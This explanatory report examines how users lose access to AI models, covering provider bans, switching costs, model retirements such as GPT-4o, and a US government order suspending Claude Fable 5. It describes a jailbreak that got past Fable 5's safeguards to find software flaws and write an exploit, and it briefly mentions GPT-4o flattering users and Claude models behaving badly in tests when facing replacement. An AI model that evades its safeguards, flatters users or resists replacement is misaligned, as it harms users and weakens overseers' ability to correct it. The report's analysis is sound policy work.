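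More recent evidence suggests that losing coding tools would reduce developers' activity much more than their output of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that successive coding tools, up to autonomous agents, together raised the number of code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. If losing the tools fully reversed those gains, a developer would make 64% fewer changes and 23% fewer releases, and the drop in releases is closer to what a customer would notice.

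Developers are reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had trouble running an experiment in which developers did some of their tasks without it. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, attributes this to developers refusing to work without AI. But their reluctance is a poor measure of how much they would lose without it, since in METR's 2025 experiment AI made experienced developers 19% slower while they believed it was speeding them up.

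*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up AI models for four working days. An English teacher changed her schedule or worked overtime, a graduate student put tasks off until the study ended, and others accepted lower standards in their writing. A few found that asking a colleague worked better. One student would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, so the study probably missed some of the times when losing access would be hardest. But it also banned every model at once. One participant normally moved from ChatGPT to Grok for another opinion, and a person who uses AI that way would lose little if a single provider banned them.

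### A concentrated market with changing leaders

Whether a user can find a substitute depends partly on how many companies sell one. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs at 40% in 2025, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Its 2026 report put those shares at 55%, 31% and 9%. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, another investor's survey, put OpenAI first with about 56% of enterprise spending. The surveys differ in dates, samples and probably in what they count, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but they all show a few companies receiving most of the spending.

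Some scholars think the economics of AI favour a single supplier. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Training a model is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once, however many customers use the result. If training costs F and answering each of Q requests costs c, one company spends F + cQ, while two companies that each train a model spend 2F + cQ in total. Tejas Narechania made the general case in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), and Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, tend strongly towards concentration. Ramzanali and Rajan add in *AI Neutrality* (2026) that training data and specialised chips are scarce, making it harder for newcomers to enter.

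They also cite a 2024 assessment by the research institute RAND among the works that find features of a natural monopoly in this market. Those features are far from proof that one company will take over. The cost formula treats all models as interchangeable, but a hospital and a games studio may want different ones and be willing to pay for both. Who bears F also matters less as Q grows, because running the models then makes up more of the total cost. And a second training run can be wasteful for society but still profitable for the company that pays for it.

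So far, the leader keeps changing. OpenAI had half the enterprise market at the end of 2023 but 25% of usage by mid-2025, behind Anthropic's 32%, according to Menlo Ventures (2025). In Ramp's data, the share of businesses using SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month of 2026. The average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21% in a month, which suggests that no provider has a secure monopoly. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concluded from earlier Ramp figures that firms still switch readily between the two biggest providers.

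Ramzanali and Rajan warn of a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months after releasing a better model, and early advantages may become lasting control. This is a real concern for customers who need the best model to compete. For example, some users of the coding tool Windsurf left for its rivals when it lost direct access to Claude in 2025. A temporary leader has much less power over customers whose work doesn't need the newest model.

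Many businesses already pay more than one provider. In Ramp's October figures, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. A business with accounts at both companies may still run all its agents on one, so it could not necessarily switch quickly. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, distinguishes using a platform from building on it. Of 75 enterprises that had OpenAI's agent tools, 52 ran their agents mainly on them, compared with only 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's.

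### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models are the only substitute that no provider can withdraw. As of late 2026, the best ones are Chinese and trail the leading hosted models by some months. A firm that was satisfied with the hosted models it used earlier in the year could therefore probably switch to an open-weight model after adapting its software, unless its product now depends on something that only the newest models can do.

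In Menlo's figures, open-weight models account for 19% of businesses' usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of their spending. This makes them cheap both as a main model and as a fallback. *Fable 5 Suspension Facts and Timeline* (Clark and Posey, 2026) advises companies to prepare a local model as a stopgap, even if it cannot match the hosted one. In the formula, a low q is acceptable if the local model cuts T from weeks to hours.

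### Why switching takes time

A programmer may need only a few minutes to switch a program to a different model, but checking that the program still works can take weeks. Developers write prompts, the instructions they send to a model, by trial and error, and a prompt that makes one model return a clean table may make another add a paragraph of advice. A customer support firm, for example, would have to run thousands of old customer questions through the new model and check the answers. It would also have to rewrite any tests written around the old model's style.

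Fine-tuned models are harder to move to another provider. A firm fine-tunes a model by training it further on the firm's own examples, and if the model is hosted, the provider normally keeps the result. The firm can reuse its examples elsewhere if it has kept them, but it must pay for the training again and test a new model. Chat histories cause a milder version of the same problem. A user may be able to export old conversations, but another company's assistant may not be able to use them as memory.

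A firm that replaces an agent also has to grant its permissions again. An agent that books travel, for example, may have access to an employee's calendar, email and company card. A bank or hospital may need its security team and lawyers to approve a new provider before any patient or customer data goes there. The technical work and the approval can happen at the same time, but whichever takes longer determines T. An unused contract with a second provider can therefore be valuable even before anyone has rewritten prompts for it.

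Surveys give more information about why firms switch models than about how long it takes. In a 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), 46% of organisations gave security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, 44% gave price and 42% performance. These were mostly planned moves. A firm that changes provider to save money can keep the old model running until the new one passes its tests, but a firm whose access is suspended has to do the same work while its service is down.

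### What outages reveal

Outages show what a very short cut-off is like, and they have become more common. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of problem reports. Across four major AI apps, the total rose from six days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

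The measure may exaggerate Claude's problems. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, and if its median includes those months, an ordinary bad day in 2026 could pass the threshold. ChatGPT had far larger peaks, including about 68,000 reports on one day in December 2025. Even so, a firm that used Claude every day in early 2026 had good reason to want a backup, whether or not it feared a ban.

A second provider may not help if both rely on the same infrastructure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, Downdetector received more than 315,000 reports in the US. A customer whose two model providers both ran on the affected systems would have lost access to both.

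Providers can reduce outages by rerouting requests to equipment that still works. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which sorts 156 serious incidents by cause, recommends more automation of this kind. Rerouting doesn't help a suspended customer, because every data centre will reject the same account. Outages also end without any action by the customer, so most people can wait. A suspended customer with no deadline for a decision on their appeal doesn't know whether to wait or start switching providers, and their losses grow while they hesitate.

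### Does dependence weaken the safety lever?

A provider that finds a dangerous fault in a model has to compare the harm of leaving it in service with the harm of removing it. The more people depend on the model, the greater the harm of removing it, and the more revenue the provider stands to lose. The provider may therefore keep running a model that it would have withdrawn if nobody relied on it.

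O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) described this problem in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for dealing with models that prove dangerous after release. They expected it to get worse as more users adopted the models for more sensitive work, and they thought customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators might push a provider not to act. They recommended preparing in advance and withdrawing the whole model only if milder measures, such as capping requests, were not enough.

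They illustrated this with two invented incidents. In one, people use a company's model to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company caps everyone's requests except those of safety-critical customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services. In the other, a model starts giving out instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers exempting approved customers, but removes the model for everyone because it decides that attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

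Providers' contracts show that they have since adopted much of the first half of this plan. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) took up the same range of measures and called for thresholds and continuous monitoring to support them. There is less evidence that providers have adopted the second half, which was to define fallbacks for downstream customers before an emergency. Anthropic's rule about dangerous machinery covers fallbacks for one kind of customer, but leaves the customer to arrange them. Clark and Posey likewise tell businesses to keep their own tested alternative.

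The best-known withdrawals fit the argument but are weak tests of it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues noted that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Claude Fable 5 had also been out for only three days when the government directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw it. The company's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed in service, so customers could go back to what they had been using the week before.

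Providers have also changed or withdrawn products that people relied on heavily. In April 2025 OpenAI took back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it had made the model flatter its users. It could do so easily because it still had the previous version. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines 30 events in which companies changed, restricted or ended AI companions. In some cases, users felt the loss of a single persona much as they would a full shutdown. Users' attachment doesn't always prevent such changes, but it can lead a company to reverse them. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested against its removal in August 2025. Because that removal was a product decision, the reversal doesn't show that users could change a provider's mind when lives were at risk.

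A list of withdrawals can't settle the question because it leaves out cases where a provider considered withdrawing a model and decided against it. Those decisions rarely become public. From outside, a company that kept a faulty model running because its customers needed it would look much like one that had found no fault.

Dependence probably makes providers much more reluctant to cut off some customers than others. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year, which suggests it isn't afraid to close accounts in general. Dropping a customer in the top 1% of spenders is harder because the provider also depends on that customer's money. A provider doesn't depend on a freelance programmer in this way, so it may find the programmer easier to cut off than a large firm that does more harm.

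A provider that hesitates to cut off access is not always wrong. O'Brien and colleagues warned that in some industries an abrupt shutdown could itself cause deaths, and a provider ought to count those deaths too. Fallbacks ease this conflict by making a withdrawal less harmful. In the rabies scenario, the company first calls its safety-critical customers after the shutdown, and they switch to less capable systems or to human operators.

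## What happens when a provider retires a model?

Users can lose a model because the provider has replaced it, even without a ban, a fault or a government order. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight Claude models that the company retired from its API between January and November 2026. Customers keep their accounts and usually get a warning, but they still have to do the testing and rewriting that any change of model requires, by a date the provider chose.

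### Why providers retire models

A hosted model occupies chips even when few people use it, because the provider has to keep its weights loaded in memory to answer promptly. Suppose one running copy needs 16 chips that cost $3 an hour each, or $1,152 a day. The cost per request is about a tenth of a cent if the copy answers a million requests a day, but rises to $1.15 if demand falls to a thousand.

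Chips are also scarce, and an old model occupies some that a new one could use. Anthropic gives this as its reason for retiring models. In September 2026 Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users for a similar reason. OpenAI told developers that it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on its forum.

Providers may also retire a model for safety reasons. Older models may have faults that the provider has since learned to reduce, and every model still in service needs its filters regularly updated. If a fault is urgent, the provider may withdraw the model with little or no notice.

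### From the announcement to the shutdown

A provider usually begins retiring a model by setting a date, recommending a replacement and emailing the customers who use it. The host may then close the model to new customers. On Bedrock, run by Amazon's subsidiary AWS, existing customers may also lose access to a model that is being retired if they don't use it for 15 days, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

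On a model's final day, either requests for it start to fail or the host sends them to another model. Requests for a retired Claude model return an error, while Google often reroutes requests for its retired models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, at the newer model's price. Rerouting may keep a shop's chatbot running, though some requests will still fail because the newer model doesn't accept all the old settings. A hospital that has tested one model on patient records might prefer an error to an untested substitute. Microsoft lets customers on its standard plans choose whether to upgrade automatically or let the model stop working.

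The table compares the rules in late 2026, but the rules for Microsoft and Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses, date from May. Amazon's newer rules come from AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

| Host | Notice or lifetime promised | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (API) | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised and image models, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months' notice |
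| Anthropic (API) | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google (Gemini API) | Varies by model | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once a newer stable version is out | Gemini 2.0 Flash: shutdown 16 months after release |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months for models launched before 7 September 2026; 6 months or 45 days for later ones | Claude Sonnet 4: 6 months |
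| Microsoft Foundry | Usually 18 months of service, with an email 60 days before the end | Two versions of GPT-4o: upgraded to GPT-5.1 in March 2026 |

These promises are not always reliable. OpenAI is giving API users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, half its stated minimum for generally available models, and has cited no safety reason. Amazon gave Claude 3 Haiku users in parts of Asia 34 days' notice. Google told Gemini 2.5 users on 18 September that it had not deprecated those models, but six weeks later it announced that it would retire two of them.

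Anthropic has also shortened its notice period. An earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon have often had more time than those who bought it directly from Anthropic. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 left Anthropic's API on 15 June 2026 but stayed on Amazon Bedrock in many regions until 14 October.

A short notice period does less harm when the replacement is nearly identical. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and will reroute Argon's users to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, after 14 days' notice. The two models have the same prices and accept the same requests, so most customers should have little to rewrite. However, Carbon may cost more per task because it may use more text to reason.

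### GPT-4o, removed twice

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. During the launch demonstration, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*), but restored the model only for paying subscribers.

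Even they did not always get the model they picked. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced, with 15 days' notice, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said that it had since built what it learned into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, so users who had moved to that model had to move again.

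The 0.1% figure may understate demand for GPT-4o. It is 100,000 people a day for every 100 million users. If the total includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share was higher among users who could choose it. For example, if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

Moving to the API did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI removed the version that matched ChatGPT's on 17 February and never offered a fixed copy of it. The newest fixed copy dates from November 2024, and OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027.

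In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both. One person called the loss "a huge blow to business". Posts that described the change as forced on users were more likely to demand rights or a say in the decision, but this correlation can't show what caused the protest to spread.

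The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters felt but not how common those feelings were. Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts, which runs to March 2026, has the same weakness because it contains only posts with the protest's hashtag. Wu found that users also objected to changes OpenAI had made while the model was still available, and that many found the replacements inadequate.

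The first safety argument for retiring GPT-4o is its tendency to please users, which was not limited to the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional connection can lead its users to oppose its removal. If so, companies would find it hardest to withdraw a model from the users it affects most.

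The users argue that adults had built work and daily habits around a particular model and that the replacements did not suit them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. That seems too simple, given how many of the posts Lai studied concerned work. A novelist can be attached to GPT-4o and still be right that its successor writes worse dialogue for her book.

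OpenAI's conduct only partly fits the safety case. It gave paying subscribers six more months with GPT-4o and left versions of it in the API, and its January announcement cited low use and better replacements. On this evidence, OpenAI had good reason to retire GPT-4o, but much less reason to do it with only 15 days' notice. After six months, a few more weeks would have added little risk and given people who relied on the model for emotional support longer to find something else.

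### What retirement costs businesses

The effects of a retirement can spread through several companies. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the automation company Make had to tell its own customers, who may never have dealt with Anthropic, that any workflow using those models would fail (*Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*).

The replacement may also be too expensive or unreliable. In *Model deprecations and replacements*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer called Greg_G described planning an app with a free version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One possible replacement cost four times as much, and the other cost the same but often repeated itself until it ran out of space. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, another developer complained that the replacement had returned only errors for days.

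Providers sometimes also retire the tools around a model. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, which had let developers build chatbots while OpenAI stored the conversations. OpenAI had given a year's notice, and *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026) warned that there would be no grace period. The change took more than replacing one model name with another, because developers had to rewrite the code that managed conversations and decide what to do with the stored conversations.

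Firms with fine-tuned models have less room to adapt. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model along with the model it was built on, so a firm that fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose its version on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's self-serve platform stops accepting new training jobs on 6 January, so by then the firm won't be able to train a replacement there. Microsoft plans to keep serving fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until October 2027, which suggests that the earlier shutdown isn't technically necessary.

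Cloud companies now sell help with moving to a new model. In June 2026, AWS (2026) introduced a tool that assesses how to move an application to another model. It never recommends a model that will be retired within 90 days, so customers don't have to move again almost immediately.

### Results that nobody can check

When a provider retires a model, scientists can no longer repeat experiments on how that model behaved, even if its replacement is better. If the original team saved the model's answers, other researchers can recheck the scoring, but they can't ask it new questions to see whether the finding holds.

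In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* that GPT-4 had become far worse at recognising prime numbers between March and June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that the first version of the study had tested only primes. They gave both versions of GPT-4 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The model's usual answer had changed, but it had not lost an ability to recognise primes. They could run this test only because OpenAI still offered the March version.

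Kapoor and Narayanan had raised the wider problem that spring, when OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a programming model that about 100 academic papers had used. After researchers objected, OpenAI agreed to keep it available to them.

The problem also affects research that uses a model only as a tool. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the #keep4o posts, and OpenAI will shut that model down in January 2027. Other researchers could then sort the same posts by hand or with a different model, but they could not repeat Wu's procedure exactly. Losing a model can also interrupt unfinished work. When Gemini 2.5 Flash briefly became unavailable months before its earliest shutdown date, one user wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* that their bachelor's thesis depended on it. The model came back the same day, and other users guessed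 that Google had switched it off by mistake.

### Preserved but unavailable

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about future models. One reason was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Another was that Anthropic was unsure whether its models have welfare that matters morally.

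Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* describes the interviews as an established practice by May 2026. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, announcing in February 2026 that paid subscribers could keep using it in the Claude app, but has otherwise continued to retire models. The company acknowledges that retirements disrupt research and force users to move to other models, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

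Preserving a model costs far less than running it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. At $25 a terabyte per month, storage costs $50, while the single running copy in the earlier example costs about $35,000. Preservation means the provider could bring the model back later, but it doesn't help a customer whose software fails today, because a stored model can't respond to requests. To restore the model's old behaviour, the provider would also need to have preserved the software, settings and instructions it ran with.

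### When the provider goes bankrupt

A promise that a provider makes only for the company's lifetime does not help if the company fails. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

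A service can survive its provider's bankruptcy, because creditors can usually get more for an app that still has its users. US law lets a bankrupt company sell its assets with a court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), Character.ai said that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to that approval. It promised that the service would keep running and that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The buyer could still close the app later, unless the sale contract requires the buyer to run it for a set period.

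Continuity and privacy conflict here. An adult who has talked to a character for two years will probably want it to remember them, which requires the buyer to have the chats. But the transfer also gives intimate conversations to a company the user never chose. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). Leaving out minors' data protects their privacy, but they also lose whatever they had built on the app.

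### What could make retirement less harmful

Longer notice would help businesses most, because they mainly need time to test a replacement. In the earlier example, running one copy for four more months would cost about $140,000, and a popular model needs many copies. The provider also couldn't use those chips for newer models. The safety objection is that a faulty model would stay in use longer. OpenAI's policy deals with this by allowing shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, though a provider could misuse such an exception just to free up chips.

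Under paid extended support, the customers who want more time pay for it. On Bedrock, many older models enter a final period of at least three months in which the model's developer can raise the price. The price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled to $6 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent and $30 per million received, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, while Microsoft grants no extensions.

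An individual subscriber can't rent a whole model, but a group might be able to. If 10,000 admirers of GPT-4o each paid $20 a month, their $200,000 would cover five running copies at the prices assumed above. The safety objection is stronger in that case, because the provider would be earning money from a model with a known fault and so would have a reason to keep it running.

Research access could be much cheaper because scientists can wait. A provider could load an old model for one week every three months, at about $8,000 per copy each time, and let approved researchers run their experiments then. Old models may have weaker safeguards, but the provider could limit and record what a small group did with them. The provider might turn away its critics, so an outside body could decide which researchers get access instead.

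Releasing old weights would help all of these users, if they could find the hardware to run them. But it might expose the provider's trade secrets and private text from the training data. The usual safety objection is that nobody can recall a released model or stop people from removing its safeguards. For hacking, this objection weakens as a model ages, because comparable open-weight models soon appear. It remains strong for GPT-4o, where the feared harm comes from ordinary conversation. Anyone could build a companion app on the released model and offer it to teenagers, and OpenAI could no longer switch a distressed user to a different model.

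## What if a government orders a cut-off, or wants to prevent one?

A government may want to use a provider's power to cut off access when it thinks a model is dangerous, but it may also want to stop the provider from using that power against it. The US government acted on both interests with Anthropic in 2026. In February the Pentagon punished the company for keeping limits on what the military could do with its models. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

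### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend software.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

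At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone and kept its other models in service.

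David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein relays it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, he said, and so "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a flaw that could make a cyber weapon work.

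The worry was serious. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. If a hostile intelligence service could get past them, it would have the stronger model's skills for the price of a subscription, and a government that waited for proof of an attack would act too late.

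In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and that no provider could yet rule out narrow ones. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, nobody could release a new model.

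The company later tested older models on the same tasks. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. These tests are good evidence that the Amazon demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says it exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, and the government has published no technical finding that contradicts this.

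Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, pointed out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two sides' accounts conflict and no public evidence settles the matter. He was inclined to believe officials who said the danger was real, but objected that they had acted without a published threshold, a written reason or an independent review. More than 80 security leaders also protested, arguing that the order took a tool from defenders without removing the risk, because comparable abilities existed elsewhere.

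Politics made the government's case harder to trust. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against a company he had already expelled from the Pentagon. That doesn't prove the order was a reprisal, because an official can dislike a company and still be right about its product. This uncertainty is one reason to want the government's evidence in writing.

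On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless coding and debugging work than before, so ordinary programmers still face some disruption.

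Anthropic promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards for future releases. This includes giving officials early access to its most advanced models, and computing power to test them. Anthropic is also drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account of the tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. A shared scale could have given the two sides clearer criteria to argue over in June, though companies have an interest in designing one that rarely justifies a recall.

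Despite the settlement, the government reserves the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. Ten days before the June order, the president signed an executive order disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Yet Lutnick announced that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request. A provider that has seen what can follow a refusal may feel obliged to comply with such a request.

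### What the shutdown cost customers

Nobody has published a measurement of customers' losses from the shutdown. The most detailed account comes from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that sued. It was building Fable 5 into its software for drafting and managing legal cases. According to TechSpot, Legion claimed that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. This is a litigant's claim about a model that had been available for three days, and Legion could presumably have kept working with Opus 4.8. But a start-up that has promised investors or clients a product based on the newest model could suffer badly from a delay even if its old product still works.

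Even if Anthropic had been able to enforce the order precisely, it would also have divided companies such as Legion. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that the start-up employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. The order would have let Legion's American lawyers test the product but barred the developers who write the code from doing so.

The harm to cybersecurity is harder to estimate. Krikorian wrote that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had helped Firefox's developers fix 271 bugs in one release of the browser. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97 of them, about 6%. On those numbers, defenders needed people to fix flaws more than they needed help finding them. Eighteen days without a better model for finding bugs may therefore have done less harm than the protest suggested, especially as the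 order did not cover Mythos Preview.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department regulates exports of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge. Its rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas gives a German colleague the plans for a controlled engine, the law can treat this as sending the plans to Germany. The department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. It used this method against Anthropic. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

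Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the programmer gets back text. Has Anthropic exported anything?

Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, and considered what the government might be controlling. One possibility is the model's weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. A second possibility is the model's answers. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify. The government could then defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, if it could show that Anthropic's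 filters did not reliably block such answers.

Access to the running model is the hardest thing to call an export. Rozenshtein noted that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend controls to foreign remote access to controlled technology. That suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover such access, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt.

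Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access which reveals nothing about the underlying technology is not a release. Fable 5's users see neither its weights nor its source code. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The government could argue that foreigners can copy a model's skills through distillation, as Anthropic has often complained. But the essay argues that if the chance of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a release, it shouldn't make access to a chatbot one either.

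The letter also didn't fit its stated legal grounds well. It cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. It named the two models rather than any dangerous answers, which undercuts the theory Rozenshtein found most useful to the government. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so the essay had better evidence on this point than he did.

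An exception in the rules adds to the government's difficulty, because software that a company has already distributed widely can fall outside the controls. According to the essay, this is a plausible defence for Anthropic. If giving people access to Fable 5 counts as releasing the software, Anthropic had arguably released it to the whole public before the letter arrived, and if it doesn't count, there was no export to control.

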